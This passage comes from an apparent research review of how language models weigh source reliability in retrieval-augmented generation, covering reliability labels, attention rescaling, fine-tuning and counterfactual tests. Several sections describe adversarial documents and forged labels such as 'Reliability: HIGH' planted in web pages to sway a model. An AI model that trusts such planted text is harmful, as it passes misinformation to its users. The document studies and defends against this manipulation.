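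They expressed these changes as shifts in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). A positive shift means the model moved towards the recommended option. Bayes' rule requires a shift of log(3r/(1 − r)).

| Stated accuracy | Shift required by Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
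| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |

Both models moved towards the recommended option even when the prompt described the predictor as always wrong. When the stated accuracy was 25%, Gemma chose the recommended option 72% of the time and Qwen 85%, compared with 49% for each without advice. Qwen gave roughly the right weight to a 95% accurate predictor but far too much to the weaker ones. Gemma's choices hardly depended on the stated accuracy, so it trusted inaccurate predictors too much and accurate ones too little.

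The same models did move away from an option when the prompt included a professor's opinion that the answer was *not* that option. They can therefore use negative evidence when it is explicit in the prompt, but they did not infer that a source's very low accuracy is negative evidence.

Describing a source in words had a larger effect than giving its reliability as a percentage. The average shift for Gemma and Qwen was 3.42 and 3.86 when the advice came from a professor, 2.08 and 2.40 when it came from the user's dog, and about 0.44 in both models when it came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". Ravikiran and Vohra also found that all four of their models followed the subject expert more often than the source with 90% reliability. However, a larger effect doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate. By the formula above, the weight that the two small models gave to the dog's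 advice would be appropriate for a source that is right 73% to 79% of the time.

Guo and colleagues' models have only about two billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and larger models may behave differently. Gemma-4-31B-it, from the same family as the smaller Gemma, responded strongly to stated reliability in Ravikiran and Vohra's test. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the small models reasoned before answering and the larger one did not.

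Some labels barely affect models. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked three commercial models and 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Labels described the comments as written by a human, by an AI or by both. People rated the fallacious comments as considerably more logical when the label named a human author, while the models' ratings hardly changed. These labels described authorship rather than reliability, and a reader can find a fallacy without knowing who wrote it. Labels probably matter more when a claim can't be checked from the text alone.

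### What models infer from a source's name

Even without a label, a prompt often shows where a document comes from, and models respond to that. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured this response in 13 open-weight models. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, place or object. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. Schuster and colleagues compared the probability of each choice with and without source names. The sources were also fictional, so the models could not draw on stored knowledge of either the facts or the sources.

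Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers, and they preferred any named source to a table marked "No source available".

The ranking is plausible as a default, but Schuster and colleagues stress that no ranking of sources is correct in every context. A government can be the less credible party in a dispute about its own conduct, and a physicist may know more about physics than a newspaper does. So these preferences are not errors in themselves, but they show what a model is likely to do when a label is missing.

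When the prompt contained the same social media table twice, under the same username, all 13 models came to prefer it to the government table, with an average shift of 30 points. Identical tables from two different users produced a similar shift of 34 points. But when a single table named both users as its source, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government table. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people supporting the claim.

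On a four-option question, a source that is right 75% of the time has a Bayes factor of 9. Two such sources with independent evidence have a combined factor of 81, but a second copy of the same report leaves the factor at 9. Schuster and colleagues tried a prompt that told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

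### Knowing which source is better without acting on it

A label is useful only if the model acts on it, and models often fail to act on what they know about a source. In the SMeL Test, Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models documents written in the style of particular publications, with a web address for each, and told them to disregard untrustworthy sources. The models could say which of the publications were more reliable when asked directly. The test examined whether they used this knowledge in three tasks:

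- answering a question when the only relevant document was untrustworthy, where the right response was to decline;
- answering a question when a reliable and an unreliable document disagreed;
- writing a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document.

The results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, depended heavily on the task. When the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a piece of fan fiction gave different figures, o3 gave the encyclopedia's figure in 97.2% of cases. When the fan fiction was the only relevant document, o3 repeated its figure in 99.8% of cases, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at declining, repeated it in 71.3%. About half of o3's summaries included material from the fan fiction.

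The model evidently distinguished between the two publications, since it chose correctly when both were present. A label may therefore help a model choose between documents but not reject a bad document that appears alone. This matters for RAG systems because a search on an obscure topic may return only one relevant page.

Models also did worse when the documents were less obviously different in style. Ahdritz and Kleiman took pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a contradictory detail such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had an error rate of 28.8% on these pairs and averaged 20.3% on the synthetic documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 24.0% and 9.3%. Many of Gemini's errors were refusals to answer, including one response that described the Reuters article as more trustworthy but still did not choose.

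These models are now more than a year old, but newer ones show the same gap. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 scenarios they built. In the relevant part, two sources disagree about a fact. One was right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers ask the model which source has the better record and, in a separate request, which version of the fact it supports. They then swap the two track records and ask again.

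If the two versions are the only possibilities, a source that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, and the model should choose the version from the source with the better record. A model that always did this would change its choice every time the records were swapped, an effect of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging the records |
|---|---|---|
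| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |

All six models identified the better source almost perfectly, but the effect of the reliability labels on their choices ranged from none to complete reversal. GPT-5.4's choices changed little, which matches Ravikiran and Vohra's test, where it barely used stated reliability. To find out whether labels work, a developer therefore needs to change them and check whether the model's choices change, because a model that can read the labels back may still not use them.

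Some models responded more to features with less bearing on the truth. Swapping the track records changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 0.7 points, while reordering the reports in the prompt changed them by about 44. But this model did distinguish repetition from independent evidence. Repeating a report changed its choices by 2 points, while giving a second speaker separate rather than shared evidence changed them by 59. So not every model has the weakness that Schuster and colleagues found, though their tables differ from these scenarios in many ways.

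Zhang and colleagues also tried to make three Qwen models use the track records by changing the prompt without adding evidence. Restating the relevant facts after the original text raised the effect of swapping the track records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 4.6 to 13.6 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source made little further difference. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence then raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. None of these prompts made the smaller Qwen3.5-9B use the track records.

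When a trusted record settled the question, all three models still answered with 100% accuracy. The disputed questions had no official right answer, so the experiment shows that the models used the track records more, not that they became more accurate. Even so, it suggests two easy improvements: repeating the labels close to the question and explaining how they should affect the answer.

### Adding media background to real conflicts

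Most of these experiments use invented sources or bare recommendations. Ge and colleagues tested labels on real web pages with the CONFACT dataset. One claim in the dataset is that the footballer Paul Pogba left the French national team in response to remarks by President Macron. A search returned a page from the Iranian Mehr News Agency that supported the claim and a BBC page that refuted it. A model with no other information about the event can judge the claim by little except the credibility of the two outlets.

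To build the dataset, Ge and colleagues collected 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged true or false. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and saved the top ten Google results for it. GPT-4 classified each page as supporting or refuting the claim and found both kinds of page for 611 claims. Human annotators confirmed that the pages conflicted for 287 of these.

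Ge and colleagues added the media background to the prompt in four ways:

- The model received each passage with a note on its outlet and answered directly.
- It received the same material and reasoned step by step before answering.
- It received an explicit instruction to filter out unreliable sources.
- It answered from each passage separately, with reasons, and then resolved any disagreement between those answers.

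The last method resembles a majority vote, whose main weakness is that it gives the wrong answer whenever misleading pages outnumber reliable ones. But because the model compares the reasons and outlets behind each answer, it can choose the minority answer.

Ge and colleagues report that information about source credibility significantly improved fact-checking when the system used it effectively, whether in the prompt or at an earlier stage. This is the most realistic evidence for labels, since the claims, pages and outlets are all real. The result calls for caution, though, because the correct answer is "no" for 486 of the 611 claims. A system that always answered "no" would score 79.5%, so background notes could raise a model's accuracy just by making it more sceptical, without improving its judgement. For this reason, Ge and colleagues also report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to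 the "yes" and "no" classes.

The ratings may also fit these claims unusually well. If the raters marked an outlet down for publishing some of the same false stories, its rating already reflects that those stories are false. A new false story from an outlet with a clean record would be harder for the model to recognize.

### When the label is wrong, missing or forged

A label that overstates a source's reliability can do more harm than no label. In the earlier example, the model gives A 70% and a source recommends B. If the source is labelled 90% reliable, the model should switch to B. But suppose the source's true reliability is now 60%, perhaps because the outlet has changed owners since it was last rated. The correct factor is then 4.5, which leaves A at 52% and B at 33%, so a model that follows the label switches to the less likely answer. Ratings therefore need a date and regular review,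 especially for sources whose quality changes quickly.

Labels also fail when a generally reliable outlet makes a mistake, because a rating describes the outlet's average reliability and the model has to judge a single report. In CONFACT, Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable, so a system that relied on those flags alone would miss most of them. Human judgement was not a safe substitute, since the annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, and Ge and colleagues found that they often overestimated them. A high rating also makes an outlet's remaining errors more persuasive, though this drawback is acceptable if the outlet is right often enough.

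When a source has no rating, Ge and colleagues' basic method marks its background as missing and leaves the model to interpret this. Schuster and colleagues' finding that models prefer named sources to a table with "No source available" suggests that a model may give less weight to a source whose background is missing. That would penalize small local newspapers and specialist sites that no service has reviewed. A better default is the average reliability of unrated sources in the collection, which a developer can estimate by checking a sample. A model can also write the missing background note, but the note depends on web searches that may return misleading pages.

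Finally, an adversary can imitate a label. A language model receives the prompt as one continuous text, and a web page can contain the words "Reliability: HIGH" as easily as the developer's program can. Ravikiran and Vohra's models abandoned 41.1% of their correct answers when told, without a name or proof, that a subject expert had chosen an option. False sentences styled as clinical guidelines were similarly effective in medical tests by Zhou and colleagues.

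The program that builds the prompt should assign every reliability label itself, based on the address it fetched the page from and not on the page's description of itself. It should put the labels in a fixed place outside the documents and remove any text inside the documents that looks like a label. These precautions do not help when false text appears on a trusted site, for example in a reader's comment or a sponsored article on a newspaper's website. In such cases, the rating has to apply to the author or section, because a rating for the whole domain would rate the comment as highly as the newspaper's own reporting.

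## Building source reliability into filtering, attention and training

A model can ignore reliability labels in its prompt, as GPT-5.4 largely did with the track records in Zhang and colleagues' test. Developers can enforce the labels by deleting low-rated documents before the model reads them, reducing those documents' weight in the model's attention, or training the model to follow the labels.

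All of these methods depend on the quality of the reliability labels. In many experiments the labels are ideal because the experimenters wrote the false documents and rated them accordingly. These experiments show the best a method could achieve. Results with model-generated labels are closer to what a developer can expect.

### Dropping documents below a threshold

The simplest way to enforce a label is to filter out every document whose score falls below a threshold. A filter can handle an unreliable document that appears alone, where labels in the prompt may fail. If a filter had deleted the fan fiction in Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, o3 would have had to answer from stored knowledge or decline.

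A filter also deletes good documents. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 documents are false, and that the filter catches 70% of the false ones but also deletes 20% of the true ones. It removes 70 false documents and 180 true ones, and the share of false documents falls from 10% to 4%. This is worthwhile if several pages contain the answer, but the filter may delete the only good source on an obscure subject.

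Deletion also treats every source below the threshold as worthless. It has the same effect as assigning each one a Bayes factor of 1, even if the correct value is 4.5.

Retrieving only from a curated collection is a very strict filter. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a service can trust such a collection but can't answer every question from it, while the open web covers almost everything with uneven quality. A milder option is to rank documents from reliable sources higher without deleting the others. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this in a small experiment, and it did worse than ordinary retrieval on some queries.

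*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared deleting low-rated documents with labelling them. A program computed the labels from each document's relevance to the question and, for news, its age. The table shows the share of questions that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered correctly.

| Question set | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Low-rated documents deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
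| EvolvingTempQA (news, with outdated pages) | 57.9% | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| HotpotQA (needs several documents) | 33.4% | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| 2WikiMHQA (needs several documents) | 36.8% | 40.2% | 32.3% |

Deletion worked best against outdated news. When the answer depended on several documents, labelling them worked better, and on 2WikiMHQA deletion was worse than doing nothing. A likely reason is that the filter sometimes removed a document the answer required.

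### Scaling down attention with CrAM

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces a document's influence without deleting it. It changes attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of a text. A model has many attention heads, and for each word or word fragment it processes, each head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the text so far. These weights determine how much the head takes from each part. CrAM lowers the weights on documents with low credibility scores, but only in the heads that seem to pass on false information.

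The method has five steps:

1. Collect about 100 questions, each with several genuine documents and one false document that supports a known wrong answer. Measure the probability that the model gives the wrong answer.
2. Set one head's attention to the false document to zero and measure that probability again. The drop is the head's contribution to the error. Repeat this for every head.
3. Rank the heads by contribution, and use another 100 questions to decide how many of the top heads to change.
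4. When a user asks a question, rescale the documents' scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0. The question itself gets 1.
5. In the selected heads, multiply each attention weight by the rescaled score, then adjust the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

The rescaled score in step 4 is (s − min) / (max − min), where s is the document's score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores among the documents. For example, scores of 10, 8 and 4 become 1, 0.67 and 0. If an attention head gives the question 20% and these three documents 30%, 20% and 30%, the adjusted shares are about 32% for the question and 47%, 21% and 0% for the documents.

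CrAM's formula always gives the lowest-rated document zero attention in the selected heads, even if it scores 9 and all the others score 10. If there is only one document, or if all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no result. CrAM therefore needs an extra rule for a lone bad document, the case where a filter is most useful.

Deng and colleagues tested three open models on two sets of general-knowledge questions. Each question came with four Wikipedia passages and one false passage, which GPT-3.5 wrote in the style of a CNN report. In one run, the passages had ideal labels, with genuine passages scored 10 and false ones 1. In another, GPT-3.5 rated every passage from 0 to 10. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from Llama3-8B.

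| Method | TriviaQA, ideal labels | TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 labels | Natural Questions, ideal labels | Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 36.8% | 36.8% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Labels in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% | 29.9% | 24.2% |
| Threshold filter | not reported | 57.7% | not reported | 26.6% |
| CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36.9% | 30.7% |

With only the four genuine passages, Llama3-8B scored 64.3% on TriviaQA and 33.1% on Natural Questions. A filter with ideal labels would achieve the same scores, because it would delete only the false passage. CrAM with ideal labels only matched this score on TriviaQA. It did better on Natural Questions, but partly because many false passages contained the right answer in statements denying it. When Deng and colleagues blanked out those mentions, CrAM with ideal labels scored lower than the model did with only the genuine passages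 in four of six comparisons, and at most 1 point higher in the other two.

CrAM's advantage over a filter therefore depends on the labels being imperfect. With GPT-3.5's scores, it beat the filter in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points, probably because heads outside the selected group can still attend to a good document that received a low score by mistake. Selecting the heads also matters, since changing all of them lowered Llama3-8B's score on TriviaQA with ideal labels from 64.4% to 51.5%.

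The GPT-3.5 scores differ from publisher ratings because the prompt told GPT-3.5 to judge each passage from its own knowledge, so they mostly reflect what that model had already learned. Given one genuine and one false passage at random, the scores would rank them correctly about 80% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the difference in style between encyclopedia and news text, and the scores would probably be less useful for news published after GPT-3.5's training.

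CrAM's results come from models of 2023 and 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The method also requires access to a model's internal calculations, so developers cannot use it with commercial models that they can reach only by sending prompts.

### Training a model to follow labels

Pan and colleagues found in 2024 that the models of the time made little use of labels in the prompt, so they trained models to use them. They called the approach Credibility-aware Generation. It has four steps:

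1. Take questions and documents from existing datasets, and split some of the documents into sentences.
2. Have a search program score how well each document or sentence matches the question, and convert the scores into high, medium and low labels.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and have it write an explanation that refers to both the content and the labels.
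4. Fine-tune a model to produce these explanations from the question and the labelled documents.

The training labels measured relevance, not truth, but Pan and colleagues also tested the trained models on false news, using 480 four-option quiz questions. In the hardest version, three of every four articles were fake. Fake articles counted as low in source reliability and real ones as high, so this part of the label was always correct.

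With labels in the prompt, the ordinary LLaMA-2-7B answered 21.3% of these questions correctly, and the trained version answered 44.2%. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 31.5%, and a trained model based on Mistral-7B scored 61.3%. Learning to use relevance labels evidently helped the models use reliability labels too. But the best model still missed more than a third of the questions, even with the fake articles labeled.

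Ordinary fine-tuning may explain much of the gain. Pan and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-7B on similar data without labels or explanations. This version scored 38.3% on the fake-news questions when given labels. On the news questions with outdated pages, it scored 58.9%, compared with 82.6% for the version trained with labels. Training with labels and explanations added much more on outdated pages than on fake ones.

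Better labels raised the trained models' scores. On MuSiQue, a difficult set of questions that require several documents, the trained LLaMA-2-7B scored 34.0% with the search program's labels and 62.6% with labels that marked exactly the passages that supported the answer. The average gain over three question sets was 14.4 points.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained much weaker results with these models in *ReliableRAG*, partly because they required an exact match, whereas Pan and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere. The trained 7B model scored only 5.8% on HotpotQA with ideal labels. Jiang, Yang and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's long explanations.

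### Scoring single facts with ReliableRAG

A false document usually contains some true statements, and a single score for the whole document cannot separate them from the false ones. ReliableRAG therefore scores individual facts. It is for questions that require several facts in sequence. For example, a model might have to identify which character became a university's mascot through a handshake deal with Walt Disney, then find when that character first appeared. One false fact in the sequence can make the final answer wrong.

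The system works as follows:

1. A language model breaks each document into short facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934".
2. A second model call rates each fact from 0 to 10. It considers whether the subject and object exist and whether the stated relation between them is true.
3. The system measures how relevant each fact is to the question and to the facts already in the chain.
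4. It combines relevance and credibility into a reliability score and keeps the facts with the highest scores.
5. A model chooses the next fact from this shortlist, or stops if the chain is sufficient. The system develops several chains in parallel and keeps those whose choices the model considered most probable.
6. The final model answers from the best chains. It receives either the facts themselves or the source documents that supplied them.

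The score in step 4 is

reliability = α · relevance + (1 − α) · credibility,

where α is 0.4. Suppose a false fact has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a true fact has 0.6 and 0.9. The false fact scores 0.48 and the true one 0.78, although a search by relevance alone would prefer the false one. Reliability thus determines which facts can enter a chain, while the model's own probabilities determine the ranking of the chains.

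Jiang and colleagues tested the system with one false document per question. The table gives exact-match scores for Llama3-8B on two question sets. For the model-made labels, a language model rated the documents or facts.

| Method | HotpotQA, ideal labels | HotpotQA, model-made labels | 2WikiMultiHopQA, ideal labels | 2WikiMultiHopQA, model-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% | 30.7% | 23.4% |
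| Threshold filter | not reported | 38.6% | not reported | 23.4% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| ReliableRAG, facts | 53.4% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 29.9% |
| ReliableRAG, source documents | 55.1% | 32.3% | 43.7% | 23.6% |

Without labels, the model scored 19.3% on HotpotQA and 12.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. All the methods raised these scores, but the quality of the labels often mattered more than the choice of method. On HotpotQA, simply putting ideal labels in the prompt worked better than ReliableRAG with model-made labels. The version that returns to the source documents lost 22.8 points on HotpotQA when the labels became less accurate, perhaps because one wrongly trusted fact can bring back a whole false document.

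Resistance to false evidence explains only part of ReliableRAG's advantage. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, an ordinary RAG system scored 23.5% with no false documents, while ReliableRAG with ideal labels scored 45.4% with one false document. Much of that difference must come from organizing the evidence into chains. Comparing ReliableRAG's scores with and without the false document would show its resistance more clearly.

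With model-generated labels, CrAM scored below the filter in seven of nine comparisons here, whereas Deng and colleagues had found it better in all six of theirs. But the filter's scores were within 0.2 points of those for labels in the prompt, so its threshold probably deleted very little, which makes this a poor test of deletion. It remains uncertain whether reducing attention works better than deletion with a well-chosen threshold.

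### What a change of label does to a verdict

All of these methods assume that a less reliable source should have less influence on the answer. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* instead proposes that the content of the evidence should determine the verdict, while labels should affect only the model's confidence and its decision to search for more evidence. The paper's counterfactual test, TrustSwap, checks whether models behave this way.

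In TrustSwap, a model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source's web domain and a label of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN. The test has three steps:

1. The model gives a verdict ("supports", "refutes" or "not enough information"), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a yes or no on whether it needs more evidence.
2. A program changes every HIGH label to LOW and every LOW label to HIGH. The texts, the source names and the other labels stay the same.
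3. The model answers again, and the researchers compare the verdict, the confidence and the search request separately.

The model always outputs its most probable next word, so the researchers attribute any difference between the two answers to the labels. They count a changed verdict only when the model's confidence was at least 0.7 in one of the two answers. They call a change between "supports" and "refutes" a reversal, and a change to or from "not enough information" an abstention change.

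The test covers 1,584 claims from three datasets, including 400 from CONFACT, the set of conflicting web pages. The table shows results for the main setting, which uses 984 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset and a neutral prompt that gives no advice about the labels. The last two columns give average changes, in percentage points, for cases in which the swap lowered the trust in the evidence.

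| Model | Verdicts changed | Reversals | Change in confidence | Change in search requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | −6.6 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO | 8.9% | 1.9% | −7.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | −11.0 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 15.0% | 2.6% | −12.4 | +17.3 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | −14.3 | +17.6 |

Veri-R1 is a model that other researchers trained for fact-checking with reinforcement learning. Across all datasets and prompts, confidence and search requests each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the swap also changed 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts and 16% to 50% of Veri-R1's.

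One claim was that the US immigration agency ICE had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from the agency's own website, 5,396 and 5,872. With HIGH labels, the 4B model after GRPO answered "supports" with a confidence of 0.95. With LOW labels, it answered "not enough information", its confidence fell to between 0.3 and 0.5 across training runs, and it asked for more evidence. By the researchers' rule, it should have lowered its confidence and asked for more evidence without changing its verdict.

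Another claim was that people had not practised social distancing at the funeral of John Lewis, the civil rights leader. When a Facebook source's reliability label changed from LOW to HIGH, the same model's verdict went from "supports" to "refutes", with a confidence of 0.95 both times. The new verdict happened to be correct, but the model reached it because of the label.

Most changes were abstentions, which made up 78% of all changes for the 4B model after GRPO. Most of these abstentions were moves to "not enough information" after trust fell. Reversals are harder to defend. The researchers argue that no weighting by reliability can explain a reversal when the swap lowers all the HIGH sources together. This claim is too strong, because their definition allows such evidence to also include MEDIUM sources. After the swap, a MEDIUM source that disagrees with the former HIGH sources has the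 higher label, so a model that weighs sources by reliability could reasonably change sides.

The researchers also tried stating their rule in the prompt, which increased the rate of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons, for example from 8.9% to 20.0% for the 4B model after GRPO. However, the prompt also included an instruction to request more evidence instead of committing to a definite verdict when only low-trust sources were available. Abstention changes accounted for 18.6 of the 20.0 percentage points, which is roughly what that instruction would produce. A prompt with the rule alone might work better.

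Training with GRPO increased the rate for Qwen3-8B in all six combinations of dataset and prompt, although the scoring rule did not refer to trust labels. In the main setting, abstention changes rose from 6.3% to 12.5% of confident cases, while reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The training data may have contributed, since the correct verdict was "refutes" for every training claim with a LOW source. But if the model had learned to equate LOW with "refutes", it should have reversed its verdicts more often, not less. The trained model also answered "not enough information" more often overall, in 26% of cases, up from 16%.

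### Trust-swap augmentation

To make verdicts depend less on labels, the researchers changed the training data and left the scoring rule alone. They call the method trust-swap augmentation:

1. Take each training claim whose evidence has a HIGH or LOW label, and make a copy with those labels swapped.
2. Give the original and the copy the same correct verdict.
3. Train the model with GRPO, using eight answers to each version and a score for format, verdict and citation of evidence.
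4. Compare each answer only with the other seven for the same version.

Suppose the correct verdict is "supports", and five of the eight answers to the swapped version give it while three abstain because the labels are now LOW. If a correct verdict scores 1 and an abstention scores 0, the average is 0.625. The correct answers are 0.375 above the average and the abstentions 0.625 below it, so training makes abstaining less likely in this situation. Changes in confidence and requests for more evidence don't affect the score, so the model can still base those on the labels.

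In the main setting, the method reduced the 4B model's rate of changed verdicts from 8.92% with ordinary GRPO to 7.80% (95% interval for the reduction, 0.32 to 2.04 points). Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 61.7%, and the model's confidence and search requests still responded to labels about as strongly as before. The rate of changed verdicts also fell significantly in three of the other five settings. When the researchers removed all the labels, which they had not done in training, the rate fell from 7.86% to 6.51%.

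These gains are small. Changed verdicts fell from an average of about 72 per run to 66. All of the improvement came from abstentions, while reversals stayed at 1.9%. For Qwen3-8B, the rate went from 15.0% to 14.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that the 8B model may have learned too little from the swapped copies because they had to train it with smaller adjustments per step to keep it stable, but they have not tested this.

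Directly rewarding the desired behaviour did not work better. One reward gave the model points when its confidence and search requests matched the trust labels. In early trials with one training run each, this appeared to reduce label-driven changes, but the effect disappeared over five runs. Another reward gave points for reaching the same correct verdict on both versions, and did not lower the rate in the main setting either. Adding this second reward to trust-swap augmentation lowered the rate to 7.32%, but the combination made search requests less responsive to the labels and did worse than plain augmentation when the labels fell by only one level.

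### Whether a label should change the verdict

TrustSwap gives two reasons for keeping labels out of the verdict. Labels can be outdated or forged, so a verdict that follows them is open to manipulation. The model can also express doubt through its confidence and search requests without changing its verdict. The other methods in this section instead use a source's reliability to decide which answer the model gives.

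The two views lead to opposite assessments of the same behaviour. GPT-6 Sol got its perfect result in Zhang and colleagues' test by changing its choice at every swap, but each of those changes would count as an error under TrustSwap.

Bayes' rule can help settle which view fits which kind of claim. Assume that a HIGH source is right 90% of the time and a LOW source 50%, and that a claim is either true or false. The first row of the table uses the fuel-cost question. The model has worked out the correct answer, $48, and gives the claim of $24 a 2% chance before reading the source. The other rows use a claim about a company's recent decision. The model knows nothing about the decision, so it starts at 50%.

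| Claim and evidence | Chance that it is true | Chance after the swap | Appropriate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trip costs $24; one HIGH source agrees | 16% | 2% | "Refutes" both times |
| The board approved a merger; one HIGH source agrees | 90% | 50% | "Supports", then "not enough information" |
| The board approved a merger; a HIGH source agrees and a LOW source denies it | 90% | 10% | "Supports", then "refutes" |

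For the checkable claim, the TrustSwap rule correctly keeps the verdict the same and changes only the confidence. But the rule also has confidence fall along with trust, which is right only when the verdict agrees with the evidence. Here the model's verdict contradicts the source, so its confidence should *rise* when the source's trust label falls.

The rule fails when the question is whether the board approved the merger. The two reports are equally plausible, so their texts give the model no reason to prefer either. A model that keeps the same verdict after the swap must either be abstaining both times or relying on something less useful, such as the order or style of the reports. A model that judges by text alone may also side with whoever writes the most convincing forgery. Most of the evidence that Wan and colleagues fabricated convinced human experts.

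Part of the disagreement is about what a verdict means. TrustSwap's prompt instructs the model to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and the two figures from ICE do support their claim, however the website is labeled. If a user wants to know whether the claim is true, the website's reliability also matters. A developer should decide whether the system judges support or truth before treating a changed verdict as an error.

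The researchers accept that a more lenient rule, under which a label may lead the model to abstain but not to reverse its verdict, can be reasonable. They suggest it for systems that pass abstentions to human fact-checkers, and recommend the strict rule for systems that publish verdicts directly or whose labels an attacker could change. But the strict rule carries a risk when verdicts are published directly, because a reader who sees only "supports" and not the low confidence beside it will not know that the source is in doubt.

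The risk of manipulation depends on how easily an attacker can change the source labels. If the developer's own program assigns labels from a protected list, forging a web page is easier than changing a label, and ignoring labels removes a useful defence. If publishers supply the labels as metadata, ignoring them is safer. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* did not test forged source metadata, and it recommends combining source ratings with a check of the content.

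TrustSwap groups claims by the labels on their evidence, not by whether the model can check them. Its overall rates therefore mix cases where changing the verdict with the labels is wrong with cases where it may be right. A better test would first ask the model each question several times without documents, to find out which ones it can answer reliably. For claims it can check this way, the test would count a verdict that changes with the labels as an error. For claims the model can't check, and where the reports on both sides are equally detailed, it would count a verdict as an error if it stayed the same when the labels were swapped.

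## Showing the model evidence on the other side

A reliability label can give a model a reason to doubt a source, but it doesn't supply an alternative conclusion. Counter-evidence, which is evidence against the conclusion that the misleading text supports, can supply one.

Papers on this remedy use "counterfactual" in two senses. Sometimes "counterfactual evidence" means false evidence, as in the MedCounterFact dataset, where trial reports describe absurd treatments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses "counterfactual claims" for health misinformation. In other papers, a counterfactual is a deliberate change to the model's input that helps to test or correct its answer.

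Three procedures use evidence on the other side:

- adding a document that opposes the claim, so that the model reads both;
- asking again with the evidence removed or its conclusion reversed, and comparing the answers;
- having a model argue the other side before the system settles on an answer.

### Adding an opposing document

A group at the University of Waterloo tested how models answer common health questions when given helpful and misleading documents together. The questions and many of the documents came from two research competitions on health misinformation, whose expert assessors had judged the documents helpful or harmful. The researchers also used adversarial documents, which a language model had written to look credible and mislead. They worded each question in three ways: neutrally, with an assumption that agreed with the right answer, and with an assumption that contradicted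 it.

The fullest account is a master's thesis by Amirshahi (2026), *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, which covers six models and eight types of document. With helpful documents, the models' answers agreed almost perfectly with the medical evidence. With adversarial documents written from scratch, agreement could fall almost to zero, and these documents did more damage than harmful ones written by people. But adding a single helpful document to a set of adversarial ones substantially improved the answers.

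One document may be enough here because it agrees with what the model learned in training. A model can often check common health claims against that training. Misinformation misled the models less on COVID-19 than on general health, which Amirshahi and colleagues attribute to safety training. If the question is about a company's recent decision, the model has learned nothing that supports the true document. Several copies of the false one might then outweigh it, since repetition alone can sway a model.

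The Waterloo researchers gave the documents directly to the models. A real system has to search for a helpful document, and an attacker can write adversarial ones that rank above it. A second search helps only if it reaches different pages, so its query should not reuse the suspect document's wording.

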